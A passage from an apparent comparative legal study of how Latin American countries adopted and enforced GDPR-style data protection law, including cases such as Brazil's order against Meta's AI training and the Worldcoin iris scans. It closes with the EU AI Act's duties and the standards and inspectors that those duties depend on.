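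Ecuador passed its law in May 2021, too late to be scored in detail. According to Carrillo and Jackson's regional survey, the law includes data portability, breach notification, impact assessments, data protection officers and heavier penalties for serious offences, so it would probably have scored higher than Brazil's. The sanctions took effect in May 2023, and in November of that year the government issued a general regulation to fill in the details.

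### Portability and breach notice

Legislators readily adopted data portability. Even Panama's 2019 law, which omits most of the GDPR's other innovations, includes it. Carrillo and Jackson trace Mexico's portability clause directly to the text that became the GDPR. Chile's law also lets people have their data sent directly to another controller where this is technically possible. Brazil's version is weaker because it depends on rules from the regulator and is limited by protections for commercial and industrial secrets, whereas the GDPR requires transfer "without hindrance".

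Uruguay's omission of data portability is surprising because the country followed Europe so deliberately. Carrillo and Jackson speculate that portability may have seemed unimportant in a small country where state agencies hold most of the personal data.

All four countries adopted breach notification, but only Uruguay adopted the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. Its 2018 amendment required notice "immediately", and a 2020 decree set the limit at 72 hours. Brazil's law left the regulator to define a reasonable period, and Chile and Mexico required notice without undue delay. Carrillo and Jackson also credit Argentina with the 72-hour rule, but Argentina was still applying its 2000 statute, so they can only have taken the deadline from its reform bills.

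Legislators who set no deadline for reporting data breaches had often postponed the decision. Brazil's authority set a limit of three working days in 2024, and Peru's new implementing regulation, in force since March 2025, sets 48 hours for the more serious breaches. Ecuador's statute itself sets a longer deadline of five working days. Chile's law refers to "undue delay", which its future agency will have to interpret.

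Chile also changed the test for when a controller must notify people affected by a breach. Under the GDPR, the controller must judge whether the breach creates a high risk for them. In both the Chilean bill and the enacted law, the duty depends mainly on the type of data, such as sensitive or financial data. A controller can check the type of data more quickly than it can estimate a risk, but the rule may not cover a dangerous leak of ordinary data.

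### Erasure without a right to be forgotten

The European right to be forgotten can apply to information that is true and lawfully published. In a 2014 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice required search engines to remove links to information that is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive for the purpose of the search. Latin American laws usually grant erasure on narrower grounds. In Uruguay, for example, a person must show an error, a falsehood or an exclusion in the data.

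Courts and legislators repeatedly resisted attempts to go further and recognise a "right to be forgotten". Mexico's data protection institute ordered Google Mexico to remove search results, but in 2016 a court found that the institute had enforced a "non-existent right". Brazilian legislators avoided the term in the LGPD, and in February 2021 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the constitution does not allow a general right to suppress truthful, lawfully obtained information because time has passed. Ecuador's National Assembly removed a right to be forgotten from the original draft of its law before approving it.

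Costa Rica is a partial exception. Its 2016 decree has a clause called the "right to be forgotten", which Carrillo and Jackson list among the decree's elements, but the clause is closer to a retention rule than to the European right. It mainly sets a ten-year limit on keeping data that may harm the person concerned.

Chile's Article 7 allows erasure on much the same grounds as the GDPR, including withdrawn consent and unlawful use. It has a similar exception for data an organisation needs to exercise freedom of opinion and information, so the two texts differ less than the public argument over the right to be forgotten suggests. But the GDPR also requires a controller that has published the data to tell other controllers to delete their links and copies, and Article 7 doesn't.

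### Data protection officers

Most of the four countries kept some version of the data protection officer but changed who must appoint one. Uruguay came closest to the GDPR, requiring an officer in public bodies and in private organisations whose main business involves sensitive data or large volumes of data. Uruguay's data protection authority expects officers to know about human rights as well as the organisation's business.

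Brazil requires more controllers to appoint a data protection officer than the GDPR does, but demands less expertise of the officer. Every controller must name a "person in charge", whatever data it handles, though the regulator can adjust the requirement to the organisation's size and the volume of its data. The duty does not extend to processors. In 2019, President Bolsonaro vetoed a clause requiring the person in charge to have legal and regulatory knowledge.

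Mexico gave the work of a data protection officer to two bodies that its transparency law had already created in each public institution. A Transparency Committee directs compliance, and a Transparency Unit helps people exercise their rights. An institution may also appoint a specialist officer. In their discussion, Carrillo and Jackson credit Mexico with this element because the two bodies do an officer's work, but they give it only partial credit in their table.

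In Chile, appointing a data protection officer is optional. *Ley 21.719*, a guide by the consultancy RSM, recommends appointing one with autonomy and sufficient powers, and explains that the law encourages companies to adopt "prevention models", or internal compliance programmes. Chile's data protection agency can certify these programmes and will list them in a public register, alongside the sanctions it imposes. Chile thus replaced a duty with an incentive, and the strength of that incentive depends on how likely a company thinks a fine is.

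### How high the fines can go

Latin American legislators raised fines but kept them far below the European maximum. They also tended to set fines in units that governments adjust for inflation rather than as a share of worldwide turnover.

| Law | Highest ordinary fine on a company | Approximate value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fixed ceiling |
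| Brazil, 2018 | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infraction | 9.2 million (2021) |
| Mexico, 2025 law on companies | 320,000 units of the official UMA index, more for sensitive data | 2 million |
| Chile, 2021 bill | 5,000 monthly tax units | 336,000 (2021) |
| Chile, Law 21.719 | 20,000 monthly tax units | 1.45 million (November 2026) |
| Ecuador, 2021 | 1% of turnover | No fixed ceiling |
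| Uruguay, 2008 | 500,000 indexed units | 57,000 (2021) |

For a large company, Brazil's cap matters more than its percentage. A company with worldwide turnover of 50 billion dollars, including 2 billion from Brazil, could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR, or 2 billion dollars. In Brazil, 2% of its turnover there would be 40 million dollars, but the cap reduces the maximum fine to about 9.2 million. The European maximum is more than 200 times higher. The Brazilian cap takes effect once a company earns more than 2.5 billion reais in Brazil, or about 460 million dollars.

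Brazil's authority has other sanctions that could cost such a company more. It can suspend the use of a database or prohibit a company from handling personal data. Bolsonaro vetoed these powers in 2019, but Congress overrode the veto.

Chile quadrupled its maximum fine between the bill and the law. ANCI gives the new maximum as 20,000 monthly tax units. That is about 1.45 million dollars at the November 2026 values in BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026), which are 72,440 pesos per unit and about 1,001 pesos per dollar. RSM notes that the Agency can exceed this maximum by fining larger companies a percentage of their revenue for repeat offences. The highest rate is 4%, as in the GDPR, but Chile reserves it for repeat offences of the most serious kind.

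### Who must assess the impact, and who sees the result

The impact assessment is the data protection duty closest to a safety duty for AI, because it requires an organisation to study the risks before it starts processing personal data. Under the GDPR, the controller decides whether its plans are likely to carry a high risk and therefore need an assessment. Three kinds of use always count as high-risk: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale handling of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The controller normally keeps the assessment and does not have to publish it. It must consult the supervisory authority only if the assessment shows a high risk that its safeguards would not reduce, and the authority then normally has up to eight weeks to give advice.

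Brazil's LGPD defines an impact report and lists what it must contain, but it imposes no general duty to write one before a risky use begins. The authority may ask a controller for a report, for example when the controller relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than on consent. It may also ask public bodies to publish theirs. European authorities can also demand to see an assessment, but the GDPR requires the controller to write it before the risky use begins. In Brazil, a company may have been using the data for years before the authority asks for a report, and a regulator with few staff can make few requests. Carrillo and Jackson's "no" is fair because Brazil dropped the requirement to assess the risk in advance.

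In Mexico, only public bodies must make an assessment, and they must do so before launching or changing a programme or computer system that involves intensive use of personal data. Sensitive data and transfers are among the triggers. The 2017 law also required them to send the assessment to the data protection institute or its state counterpart 30 days before launch. The regulator therefore saw every assessment, whereas regulators under the GDPR receive only the most worrying ones. The Mexican regulator's recommendations were not binding, and a public body could skip the assessment in an emergency or if it judged that making one would defeat the purpose of the programme.

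Uruguay replaced the GDPR's general test for requiring impact assessments with a list. Controllers and processors must carry out an assessment if they handle sensitive or specially protected data, profile people, target vulnerable groups, handle very large amounts of data, or send data to countries without adequate protection. Carrillo and Jackson think the list could require assessments more often than the GDPR does. It also makes violations easier to prove, because the regulator only has to show, for instance, that a company handled health data, not how risky this was.

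Chile's enacted law follows the GDPR most closely. Article 15 ter requires the controller to assess any use of data likely to carry a high risk before starting it, and lists cases that always need an assessment, including automated profiling, large-scale use of data and systematic monitoring of public places. But consulting the Agency about a high risk appears to be voluntary. The Agency must also publish guidance and a list of uses that require an assessment. Without that list, each company would have to decide for itself which of its systems were risky. El Mostrador's opinion column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argues that the latest postponement makes sense only if the government uses the extra ten and a half months to appoint the Agency's council, set the Agency up and publish the guidance on time.

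Some authorities promote impact assessments where the law does not require them. In 2020, the Argentine and Uruguayan data protection authorities published a joint guide to these assessments, which includes a matrix for rating risks and cites the GDPR as an inspiration. Argentina's statute does not require the assessments, so companies there are free to ignore the guide.

### Automated decisions and the human reviewer

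Carrillo and Jackson left out the rules on automated decisions, presumably because they tracked the GDPR's innovations and the 1995 Directive already had such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

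Older Latin American laws had versions of the GDPR's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Argentina's 2000 law forbids courts and public authorities from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of a computerised profile, but the ban does not cover companies. Uruguay's 2008 law lets people challenge decisions by companies as well as public bodies, and ask what criteria and program were used. The wording of Uruguay's provision closely follows Spain's 1999 data protection law.

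Brazil's rule on human review of automated decisions went through several versions in less than a year. Article 20 of the LGPD, as enacted in August 2018, gave people a right to have "a natural person" review decisions that were based solely on automated processing and affected their interests. It expressly covered profiles of their work, consumption and credit. In December 2018, President Michel Temer removed the words "a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. When Congress approved the measure, it restored human review but allowed the regulator to adapt the requirement to the size of the organisation and the volume of its data.

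Bolsonaro vetoed even this softer version in July 2019. The official reasons were that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit scoring. The government expected this to reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation. Congress let the veto stand, although it overrode his veto of the authority's power to suspend databases.

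Brazilians can still request a review of an automated decision, but Brazil adapted the right by removing the guarantee that a human will carry it out. That guarantee would have required companies to keep paying trained staff. A bank could instead run an application through a second program, or through the same one with corrected data. That may fix an error in the data but is less likely to reveal a flaw in the model. The European Commission still found Brazil's data protection adequate in January 2026.

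Brazil weakened one safeguard in Article 20 but kept others, including one that is not in the GDPR. A company must explain the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision on request, though it may withhold commercial and industrial secrets. If it withholds them, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. The GDPR gives authorities general audit powers, but it has no clause linking a refusal to explain with an audit for discrimination.

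Chile and Ecuador went further than Europe in some respects. Chile's Article 8 bis applies to decisions "based on" automated processing, without the GDPR's word "solely", so a company would find it harder to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must provide an explanation, human intervention and a chance to request a review. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, though it separately gives people access to information about the logic involved. Ecuador's law covers decisions based "solely or partially" on automated evaluation and lets people demand a reasoned explanation.

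Mexico's 2025 data protection law for companies lets people object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects their interests. This right is the law's main addition, and little else changed for companies. This suggests that legislators could adopt a rule on automated decisions without also adopting impact assessments or data portability.

### What a comparison of texts leaves out

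The nine elements all come from the GDPR, so the comparison cannot show what Latin American legislators added. Chile's definition of sensitive data, for instance, includes a person's socioeconomic situation, which the GDPR's does not. This could matter a great deal to lenders and marketing firms. Carrillo and Jackson also point out that Uruguay requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. This requirement, known as privacy by design, is a European idea but is not one of their nine elements.

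Carrillo and Jackson selected the four countries because their governments had made deliberate efforts to respond to the GDPR. Panama, which omitted most of the GDPR's innovations, appears only in their wider survey, and Nicaragua had not revised its 2012 law. The table therefore shows what willing countries adopted, and average adoption across the region is probably lower.

A statute may also leave decisive details to a regulator. Brazil's regulator made the duty to report data breaches much more precise in 2024 by setting a three-day limit, although the text of the LGPD stayed the same. A clause can remain vague if the regulator never writes the rules it depends on. A score based on the text also misses the differences in legal culture that Boshe and Goberna Caride stress.

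A score also doesn't show whether anyone has to obey the law yet. By the study's measure, Chile now has the closest match to the GDPR of the four countries, but its companies don't have to comply until October 2027.

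## What data protection authorities have been able to enforce

The practical effect of a data protection law depends largely on who enforces it. Latin American legislatures gave that job to different kinds of bodies, including new agencies, ministries and an established competition regulator.

The economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor proposed a general theory of why borrowed law often fails. In 2003 they compared 49 countries, some of which had developed their own legal systems and some of which had imported them. They called an importing country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Unreceptive importers scored lower on "legality", a combined measure of things such as court efficiency, corruption and the risk that the state would seize property. How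 a country had received its law also mattered more than whether that law was English, French or German in origin.

"The Transplant Effect" argues that law works only if people understand it well enough to use it and to demand that officials enforce it. Without that demand, the law goes unenforced. With it, judges and lawyers improve the law through practice. By this reasoning, most of Latin America should be fairly receptive to data protection law, because habeas data had already made its central rights familiar.

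### Independence, staff and budgets

The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to be completely independent and to have the staff and money they need. Few Latin American authorities meet either standard.

| Country and body | Independence | Staff and budget | Investigations and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, ANPD | Agency with autonomy by statute, linked to the Justice Ministry | 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns | 42 inspection proceedings; eight decisions with sanctions in 2023 and 2024 |
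| Mexico, INAI (until March 2025) | Autonomous under the constitution | About 1 billion pesos a year, shared with access to information | Fined companies; could challenge laws in the Supreme Court |
| Mexico, Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Government | Ministry under the president | Part of the ministry | Inherited INAI's open cases |
| Colombia, Superintendence of Industry and Commerce | The president appoints its head | Shared with competition and consumer protection | Regular orders and fines against companies |
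| Argentina, AAIP | Separate body under the cabinet chief's office; director has a five-year term | Shared with access to information | Statute caps a single fine at 100,000 pesos, now about 60 US dollars |
| Uruguay, URCDP | Unit of the e-government agency, which answers to the presidency | Shared with the e-government agency | No comparable total |
| Peru, ANPD | Part of the Justice Ministry | Part of the ministry | Fines companies; no comparable total |
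| Chile, Personal Data Protection Agency | Autonomous by statute | No governing council as of early December 2026 | None |
| Costa Rica, Prodhab | Belongs to the Justice Ministry | No comparable figure | No comparable total |
| France, CNIL (for scale) | Independent authority | Nearly 300 people and over €25 million a year | 87 sanctions and €55.2 million in fines in 2024 |

The table has gaps partly because some regulators share their lawyers and inspectors with a consumer agency or a ministry, so they have no separate budget to compare.

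Even so, France has over four data protection staff per million inhabitants, whereas Brazil has about one, counting interns. In Uruguay, an academic told Veronese and colleagues that the country might comply only partly with the GDPR in practice because it needed more staff, money and training. The academic thought some EU members had the same problem.

Uruguay and Argentina have kept their adequacy decisions even though their data protection authorities have weak formal independence. The European Commission evidently accepts a regulator inside the executive branch if it finds that the regulator can act freely in practice.

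Carrillo and Jackson found that Latin American statutes tend to leave the details to later regulation. These small authorities therefore also have to write much of the law before they can enforce it.

### Brazil's slow start

Brazil's Congress included an authority in the LGPD in 2018, but President Temer vetoed that provision, arguing that only the executive could propose a new public body. In December he created the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) by provisional measure and placed it within the presidency. Souza (2024) notes that it began without extra spending or staff of its own. Its first five directors, three of them former army officers, took office in November 2020, about two months after the LGPD came into force.

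The ANPD issued its first fine in July 2023, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. Telekall, a very small telemarketing company, had to pay 14,400 reais, or about 3,000 US dollars. The ANPD could hardly have fined anyone much earlier, because it published its method for calculating fines only in February 2023.

TozziniFreire, a Brazilian law firm, counted 42 inspection proceedings by Brazil's data protection authority, half of them concluded. The authority imposed sanctions in eight of the first nine sanction cases it decided and dismissed the other. Most of these cases concerned public bodies, which the LGPD does not allow it to fine. Iamspe, which provides health care to São Paulo state employees, had failed to secure their data or tell them properly about a breach. According to TozziniFreire, it received two warnings and orders to improve its security and communicate more clearly.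 In another case, the charges included failing to send the authority an impact assessment, so Brazil's weaker version of that duty, which applies only on request, has had some practical use.

The authority's legal position and staffing have since improved. In February 2026 Congress confirmed its upgrade to a regulatory agency. The resulting statute, *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), guarantees the agency's technical, decision-making and financial autonomy, though the agency remains linked to the Justice Ministry. Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, estimate that the agency's staff could grow from about 50 people in 2021 to more than 400 in 2026.

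That estimate depends on filling the new posts. The ANPD told Congress that it had 218 people in September 2025, a selection process for up to 213 temporary staff, and 200 new permanent posts for specialists. Not all of the extra people will work on data protection, because the government also made the agency responsible for a new law protecting children online. In the ANPD's *Relatório de Gestão da Ouvidoria*, the agency's ombudsman describes a reduced staff facing more demand in 2025. Palhares and Villela still thought the regulator had become stricter and more proactive that year, with inspections covering biometric data, international transfers and data protection officers.

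### The order against Meta

The ANPD's most important AI case came before this expansion. On 26 June 2024, Meta introduced a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public Facebook and Instagram posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop or pay a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 US dollars) for each day it failed to comply.

The authority used its power to prevent serious harm during an investigation, so it did not have to prove a violation first. It gave four preliminary reasons: Meta probably lacked a valid legal ground for this use, had explained it poorly, had made it too hard to object, and was using children's data without enough protection.

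Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider its order. The authority refused on 10 July but gave the company more time to show that it had complied. A week later Meta suspended some of its generative AI features in Brazil. It also negotiated a compliance plan, and the ANPD conditionally lifted the order on 30 August. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler form for objecting, and wait 30 days after the notice before using their posts. People without Meta accounts could object too. The company could not train on the data of under-18s while the main investigation continued.

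The ANPD changed the behaviour of Meta, one of the world's largest companies, within weeks. Meta probably wanted to avoid a wider ban, lawsuits and a long dispute in one of its largest markets. The daily fine can hardly explain the change, since Meta made more than 100 million dollars a day in profit in 2023. But the ANPD did not get everything its first order implied. Meta could train AI on adults' posts without their consent, as long as it told them and let them object.

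European regulators got a longer pause without a formal order. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company in June 2024 to delay the same kind of training. Meta resumed in May 2025 after changing its notices and objection form. Brazil's smaller authority obtained broadly similar terms much sooner. The European dispute may have helped, since it had already shown what Meta would concede.

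### Mexico abolishes its authority

Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) was, on paper, the region's strongest data protection authority. It had constitutional autonomy from 2014, the Senate chose its commissioners, and it could ask the Supreme Court to strike down laws. In 2021 it challenged a national register of mobile phone users that would have held their biometric data, and the court annulled the register in April 2022.

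The institute's independence depended on politicians continuing to appoint its commissioners. The government and the Senate did not fill vacancies, so from April 2023 it had only four of its seven commissioners, one too few to hold a valid meeting. That August, after almost five months without a valid meeting, the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four.

In December 2024 Mexico's Congress amended the constitution to abolish INAI, the data protection institute, and several other autonomous bodies. The government argued that they were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. The Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Government took over INAI's data protection functions and pending cases on 21 March 2025. It supervises companies and the federal executive, while internal control bodies supervise the courts and Congress. People can challenge a decision before specialised judges through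 an *amparo*, a constitutional action.

The Secretariat is a ministry whose head the president can dismiss at will. It can still investigate a bank or a telephone company, but it is much less likely to restrain the government it belongs to. In mid-2025, a few months after INAI was abolished, Congress approved a biometric version of the national identity number. INAI could have challenged that law in the Supreme Court, as it had challenged the phone register.

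### Chile's unfinished agency

Chile's 1999 law left people to defend their rights in court, usually at their own expense. The new agency was supposed to change this, but it still had no governing council on 1 December 2026, the new law's original start date.

An earlier attempt to appoint the council had already failed. *La insoportable levedad de los nombramientos* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, blames the government for trying to impose nominees without guaranteeing political balance, and presents the failure as one of several causes of the postponement. This is a critic's account, but the appointment rule does make agreement across parties almost unavoidable, because two thirds of senators must approve the council, or 34 in a full Senate of 50.

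President José Antonio Kast proposed five new members on 2 December, one day after the original start date, according to *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso* (Zecchetto, 2026). The Senate's constitution and economy committees must examine the proposal before the vote.

Under the government's original postponement bill, the first council was to be in place at least twelve months before the law took effect so that it could prepare, according to Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026). The final date is 15 October 2027, so even immediate approval in December would leave less than eleven months. The bill allowed the council to issue rules during the preparation period, but they would not be binding until the law took effect.

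The bill would also soften the first year by letting the agency give any organisation a written warning during the first twelve months, an option previously limited to smaller firms. If the agency uses that option widely, large companies may face few fines before late 2028. According to the Senado de Chile, former senator Felipe Harboe proposed instead phasing the law in while keeping its substantive rules in force, so companies would have had to comply even if the agency was not yet ready to punish violations.

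### Colombia's established regulator

Colombia's 2012 law gave responsibility for data protection to an existing regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, instead of a new one. The Superintendence already had offices, procedures, investigators and experience defending its decisions in court. It had also supervised the use of credit data under a 2008 law.

Colombia's data protection authority can order companies to change their practices and can fine them. In January 2019, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, it ordered Facebook to improve security for its Colombian users and to have an independent body certify the changes. In effect, the regulator used a general data protection law to require an audit, so it didn't have to inspect Facebook's systems itself. It fined Rappi, a Colombian delivery company, the same year and later issued orders to Zoom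 and WhatsApp.

Colombia's arrangement has two main weaknesses. The president appoints the superintendent, who also has competition and consumer cases to pursue. The Superintendence also cannot fine public bodies and must refer their violations to the Inspector General's office. Colombia therefore enforces data protection more regularly against companies than against the state, although habeas data arose in the region largely from fear of the state.

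### Iris scanning as a regional test

Worldcoin, now called World, allows a comparison of enforcement across countries because it reached several of them within a short time. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, scans people's irises with a metal sphere to confirm that they are human, and has usually rewarded them with cryptocurrency. Worldcoin launched worldwide in July 2023. European-style laws treat iris data as sensitive because it is biometric, and the reward raises doubts about whether people consent freely.

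Argentina's data protection authority opened an inquiry into Worldcoin in August 2023. A year later, the consumer authority of Buenos Aires Province fined the Worldcoin Foundation 194 million pesos, then about 200,000 US dollars, for abusive contract terms. The fine was nearly 2,000 times the maximum single fine in Argentina's data protection statute.

Brazil acted fastest. The ANPD opened an investigation when the project launched there in November 2024, and on 24 January 2025 it banned payment for iris scans. It reasoned that the money could influence people, especially poorer ones, to give consent they would otherwise refuse. The company could still scan volunteers without paying them. The authority rejected an appeal and threatened a daily fine if payments resumed.

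Colombia's regulator took longer but imposed a stricter measure. It brought charges in August 2024, and in October 2025 it ordered the project to end its processing of sensitive data in the country. Chile had no data protection authority to take up the case.

The authorities therefore reached separate decisions at different speeds. The Ibero-American network can coordinate inquiries, as it did over ChatGPT in 2023, but it cannot issue binding orders. A company could lose in Brazil and keep operating in Colombia for another eight months. Late orders also give limited protection to biometric data, because people cannot replace their irises if the data leaks.

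The EU's response was also uneven, even though it has binding procedures for such cases. Spain used an emergency power to halt the scans in March 2024, and Portugal followed weeks later. The Bavarian authority, which led the European investigation, did not decide until December 2024, when it ordered the company to set up a proper procedure for deleting data. Brazil's response took ten weeks, which was quick by comparison.

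### Courts, prosecutors and consumer bodies

Counting only the authorities' fines understates enforcement in Latin America, because courts and other agencies also act. In May 2020, before the LGPD was in force or the ANPD had directors, Brazil's Supreme Court suspended a measure that required telephone companies to give the state statistics institute their customers' names, numbers and addresses. In December 2019, the national consumer secretariat had fined Facebook 6.6 million reais over the Cambridge Analytica affair, more than 450 times the ANPD's first fine.

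Chile's Supreme Court decided an even more technical case without a specialist regulator. In August 2023 it ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells headsets for recording brain activity, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator. In Argentina, judges stopped the City of Buenos Aires from using its facial recognition system in 2022 after civil society groups sued. Costa Rican prosecutors raided the presidential office in 2020 while investigating a government data analysis unit.

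These institutions have strengths that many data protection authorities lack. Judges can usually overrule ministers, prosecutors can seize evidence, and consumer bodies can sometimes impose larger fines. But they mostly respond to a complaint or scandal, and a court ruling may protect only the person who sued. They are less suited to checking whether hundreds of companies wrote an impact assessment before launching a system. The Chilean case also depended on a claimant who had spent years promoting laws on brain data, and few users of such a headset have comparable experience.

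### Europe's uneven record

Enforcement is uneven in Europe too. Ireland imposed €652 million in GDPR fines in 2024, almost twelve times France's total, mainly because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Spain imposes many smaller fines. The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that about 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

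Cross-border cases have been especially slow because the authority in the company's home country normally leads them. The EU adopted new rules in late 2025 to speed them up. A small number of fines in Brazil or Peru is therefore weak evidence that a transplanted law has failed. The more telling differences are that European authorities have survived changes of government and that their largest fines are big enough to matter to the largest companies.

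### How well the transplant effect fits

Parts of this record fit Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard's theory. The Peruvian interviewee who said the 2011 law was never applied blamed a lack of public understanding, which is close to the explanation the theory gives. Costa Rican interviewees told Veronese and colleagues that the Spanish model brought legal parity with Europe but came from a very different social and cultural setting.

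The main cases are harder to explain by how receptive each country was to data protection law. Argentina had a constitutional habeas data right and adopted its law early, so it should count as receptive. Yet inflation has reduced its maximum single fine to about the price of a meal for two, and Congress has not raised it. Chile's 1999 law was weak because legislators did not create an authority to enforce it, regardless of what the public knew about data protection. In Mexico, the right was familiar and the authority worked for more than a decade, until a governing majority abolished it. Brazil's enforcement improved within a few years as its authority gained staff and independence, which is too fast for a change in legal culture to be the main cause.

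Administrative capacity and political support explain these four countries better. They also explain Colombia, where an existing regulator could start work at once. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and Lazarotto (2026) similarly argue in *The Rise of AI Authorities?* that institutional capacity, budgets and political economy reshaped the broad European-style statutes in the region's newer data protection reforms. They expect AI laws to follow the same pattern.

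Eight countries' experience with one kind of statute is too little to test the result of Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, who measured whole legal systems. Public demand may also work through politics, since voters who care about privacy make it riskier for politicians to underfund or abolish a regulator. But Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard treat receptiveness mainly as a feature of how a law arrived. In Mexico and Brazil, decisions politicians made years later had more effect on whether anyone could enforce the law.

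## What the AI Act's safety duties require and what they depend on

Weak administration limited Latin American data protection more than unfamiliar legal ideas did, and the AI Act needs more administration than the GDPR does. Several of the Act's duties depend on technical standards, testing bodies and market inspectors that the EU built up over decades of regulating products. A country that copied only the Act's text would have to find substitutes for them.

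The Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model (or have one developed) and supply it under their own name. Deployers, who use a system in their work, have fewer duties. For example, a software company that sells a tool for scoring loan applicants is a provider, and the bank that uses the tool is a deployer.

### A product-safety law

The GDPR is largely self-contained. A country can put its principles, rights, duties and supervisory authority into one statute.

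The AI Act follows the method that the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. The law lists general requirements that a product must meet before sale, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations made up of national standards bodies. If a provider follows an officially recognised "harmonised standard", authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The provider then checks the system itself or, in some cases, pays a notified body, which is a government-approved testing organisation, to do so. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

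The Act leaves much of the detail to standards. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but does not set the level for a tool that screens job applicants or define how to measure it. A standard can at least specify how to choose a measure and run the tests. Without one, the provider chooses its own measure, and an inspector who finds it unsuitable can enforce only the general requirement that accuracy be appropriate.

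The Act gives individuals few rights. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an annotated copy of the law, lists a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to compensation, so injured people have to sue under other laws, such as product liability law. Habeas data had made the GDPR's individual rights familiar in Latin America, but experience with it does not prepare anyone to run a conformity assessment.

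The two models partly overlap. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, much as the GDPR requires impact assessments for data, and the GDPR also provides for certification and codes of conduct. But the GDPR's main duties could take effect without certification or codes, whereas the EU found that it could not start the AI Act's high-risk rules on time without standards. In July 2026 it postponed those rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble gives late standards and missing national authorities as the main reasons.

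### The duties and the institutions behind them

The table divides the Act into parts that another country could enact separately. The last column gives the EU dates after the 2026 amendments.

| Part of the Act | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Who checks | What it presupposes | Applies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Art. 5) | Providers and deployers | Avoid ten listed practices | Market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | A regulator that can investigate and fine | Since February 2025; two bans since 2 December 2026 |
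| Risk classes (Art. 6, Annex III) | Providers | Decide whether a system is high-risk | Market surveillance authorities, afterwards | Official guidance, a public register and existing product-safety laws | From 2 December 2027; from 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Risk management, logging and human oversight (Arts. 9–15) | Mainly providers | Control risks, keep records and let people intervene | The provider first, then market surveillance authorities | Technical standards and inspectors who understand test results | Same dates |
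| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess risks to people before first use | Market surveillance authorities receive the results | An authority with time to read them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Conformity assessment (Arts. 40–43) | Providers | Show that the system meets the requirements before sale | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Standards bodies, and a system for approving testing organisations | In practice, with the high-risk rules |
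| Monitoring and incident reports (Arts. 72–73) | Providers | Track performance after sale and report serious incidents | Market surveillance authorities | An office that can investigate reports | In practice, with the high-risk rules |
| Documentation for general-purpose models (Art. 53) | Model providers | Document the model for the regulator and for companies that build on it | AI Office | Enough leverage to obtain documents from foreign developers | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
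| Duties for systemic-risk models (Art. 55) | Providers of the most capable models | Evaluate and red-team the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | AI Office | Specialists who can evaluate advanced models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

### Bans and risk classes

The bans are the easiest part to copy because they need no technical standards. The original eight bans include social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except in narrow cases. The Omnibus added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

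Enforcing the two new bans will still take technical skill. A provider whose system is not meant to generate the banned material breaks the law only if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly do so and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority would have to test the system and compare its safeguards with the best available. The European Union expressly leaves room for lawful red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, but the ban does not require providers to do it.

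The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by two routes. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The second covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where an EU product law listed in Annex I requires an outside assessment. A country without comparable laws on medical devices or lifts could copy Annex III, but it would lack the product laws that the second route relies on.

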